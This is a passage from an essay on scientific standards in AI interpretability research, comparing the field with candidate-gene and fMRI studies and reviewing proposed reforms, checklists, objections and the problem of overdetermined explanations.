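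By 2009 there was strong public evidence against the finding. Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies with 14,250 participants and found no such interaction between the gene and stress. Two years later, Duncan and Keller reviewed a decade of similar research across psychiatry and found that 96% of first reports of a gene-environment interaction were statistically significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. Supporters could still cite a 2011 meta-analysis of 54 studies by Karg and colleagues, which supported the original finding.

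The journal *Behavior Genetics* tightened its rules for candidate gene studies in 2012, asking for adequate samples, correction for multiple tests, and replication of new findings. Yet Border and colleagues wrote in 2019, ten years after the analysis by Risch and colleagues, that interest in candidate gene hypotheses remained strong. They tested 18 of the most studied depression genes in samples of roughly 62,000 to 443,000 people. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

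The old studies were far too small. A variant might make up 41% of the gene copies in people with depression and 40% in everyone else, a difference typical of the real effects found since. A study with 500 people in each group would detect this difference less than 8% of the time, while a variant with no effect would appear significant 5% of the time. A positive result would therefore barely help distinguish a variant with a real effect from one without.

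Genome-wide association studies largely replaced this approach. They test variants across the whole genome and usually require p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million tests. To reach that threshold, research groups had to pool their data. In 2018, Wray and colleagues combined data from about 135,000 people with depression and 345,000 without it, and identified 44 regions of the genome associated with depression.

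A better method and shared data therefore did more to end candidate-gene studies than failed replications had. The new method also gave geneticists plenty to publish, so they could abandon candidate genes without giving up their careers. For a SHAP user who wants to predict the effect of a change, the closest equivalent is to rerun the model with that change. This works better than SHAP but is too simple to be the subject of a new paper.

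### Registered reports in psychology

In a registered report, a journal reviews the research question and methods before the researchers collect their data. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. This changes the researchers' incentives, because they no longer lose a publication if the result is negative.

In a 2021 study, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may have chosen registered reports for hypotheses they already doubted, and more than half of the reports were replications. But only about half of those that weren't replications had a positive result. The difference is so large that selective publication or flexible analysis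 probably explains much of it.

Registered reports might be harder to enforce in interpretability than in psychology. A psychologist who secretly ran an experiment with 300 volunteers before registering it would waste a lot of money if reviewers then asked for changes. A team with a new saliency method could run the weight randomisation test in an afternoon, see that the method passed, and then submit the test as a plan. Reviewers could reduce the problem by choosing the models and data themselves after accepting the plan.

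### Reforms proposed for interpretability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should compare it with results from an altered network, report how much it varies, and state what kind of claim they are making. Full randomisation is one option for altering the network. Researchers can also reset just one part to find out whether a result depends on it. Some of these comparisons require only one run of the network.

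The paper also offers a general measure of error. For an explanation e, it is

L(e) = the average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer from e),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. A lender's questions might all be of the form "How would the risk score change if this applicant's debt fell by $1,000?" The lender could rerun the model to get the true answers and compare them with the predictions from a SHAP chart. The researchers don't expect every paper to use this notation, but they want authors to be able to say which questions an explanation is supposed to answer.

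This reform mainly addresses missing standards. For probes, comparison with random networks removed some false findings, which is some evidence that the reform works. Korznikov and colleagues used a similar approach for SAEs, with precedents going back to the sanity checks of 2018. No one has measured how many papers now include such comparisons.

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist with five questions:

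- Does the paper define precisely what it is trying to explain, and for whom?
- Could an experiment prove its main claim wrong?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits its stated aim?
- Does it describe a specific real use?
- Has it tested the explanations on that use, with the people they are meant for?

The checklist responds to the shortage of definitions and user studies they found in their audit. They also want reviewers to give credit for defining a problem well or designing a good evaluation, which would change incentives. They cite earlier papers that meet individual criteria, but acknowledge that perhaps no paper meets all five. The checklist appeared in 2026, and no published evidence yet shows that it has changed papers or reviews.

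Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research by whether it helps someone make a decision or improve a model. They ask how precisely a paper describes the action it recommends and how well the researchers tested that action. They object to "grading on a curve", in which researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other. A method for changing a model's behaviour should also beat ordinary prompting or fine-tuning. Some work already passes this kind of test. In one of their examples, researchers traced which demonstrations were harming a robot's training and got leading results with a third of the original data.

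This proposal targets incentives and the lack of a clear measure of success. The best evidence for it predates the proposal. Google DeepMind's team made SAEs a lower priority partly because a simple probe had beaten them on a practical task. But that is one team, and it already wanted practical results.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how the same kind of network worked. A third paper later found that both were partly right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a website where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and link each claim to the evidence it depends on. Users would gradually turn lessons from these posts into guidelines that anyone could challenge.

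The website addresses ignorance by gathering criticism, much of which is now scattered across forum comments, social media and private messages. It also addresses incentives by giving reviewers a public record of their work. Unlike the proposed refutations track, it would accept results too small for a paper. But it has no users yet, and the people with the most useful criticism may not have time to post it. Lan and colleagues accept that the plan depends on active participation.

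None of these reforms deals directly with software defaults, although the fMRI figures suggest that defaults can matter more than advice.

### Objections to common standards

Some researchers think it is too early for standards. If many current methods are broken, rules based on them could steer the field in the wrong direction, and it might be quicker to discard them and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about existing ones. They also think years of small improvements without such goals would waste more time than they saved. Lan and colleagues agree that a young field needs freedom to experiment, but believe it now has enough experience to set minimum requirements. They would keep the guidelines open to revision, and advise against relying on any audit system until people have tested it in practice.

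The field already has several overlapping proposals. Lee and colleagues want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes its own evaluation framework with five dimensions. If authors can choose among several checklists, they may choose the one their method passes, as they can with tests of faithfulness.

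Another objection is that standards favour whatever is easy to measure. The researcher David Bau has defended curiosity-driven work because nobody can predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't expect every paper to have an immediate application, and that exploratory work remains necessary. This exception protects exploratory work only if reviewers remember it. A reviewer with ten papers to read may find it easier to ask for a benchmark score than to judge whether an odd observation is promising.

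An explanation might improve a benchmark score by chance or for reasons unrelated to its content, so *The Dead Salmons* argues that tests of usefulness also need random comparisons and error estimates. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to check automated scores against how well people perform a real task. This would make it harder to optimise a meaningless score, but it would bring back the cost of user studies.

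The fMRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham show that this worry is realistic. Their threshold came from a simulation with particular settings, but researchers could cite it for almost any analysis. Lan and colleagues try to avoid a similar outcome by treating guidelines as one part of a judgement and not as proof of quality, though busy reviewers may not use them that way.

### Where the comparison with other sciences fails

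Brain researchers can't replace a person's brain with a random one of the same design, so Eklund and colleagues used scans of people at rest instead. Critics could reasonably question whether those scans were free of consistent activity. In one of the datasets, noise from the body produced false positives even with permutation tests, until the team cleaned the data. A researcher with access to a network's weights can build a random version of the network in seconds and run it as often as she likes. Time and money are therefore much weaker excuses for skipping the test than they were in genetics, where better evidence required far larger samples.

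Interpretability is harder in another respect, because several explanations of how a network produced its output may fit the evidence equally well. Whether a gene variant is more common in people with depression has only one answer, and researchers can find it with a large enough sample.

Suppose a lender's network has two internal units, A and B, that both switch on when an applicant has missed a payment, and the network refuses the loan if either is on. One researcher activates only A and gets a refusal, so she concludes that A is the mechanism. Another does the same with B. Each can repeat the experiment and get the same result. If the first researcher checks her explanation by switching off A for an applicant who missed a payment, the network still refuses the loan because B is on. The researchers would discover that each unit backs up the other only if they switched off both.

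*The Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination, and cites studies of small networks in which exhaustive searches found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. More targeted experiments can rule out some of these explanations, but researchers don't know in advance which units to test together. A network with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, and a backup might involve three or more units. Looking for the simplest explanation doesn't always help, since A and B are equally simple.

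The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, instead of choosing one. This is practical for a research paper or an internal audit. It is less practical for a refusal notice, which has room for only a few reasons, so the lender would still need a rule for choosing which explanations to include.
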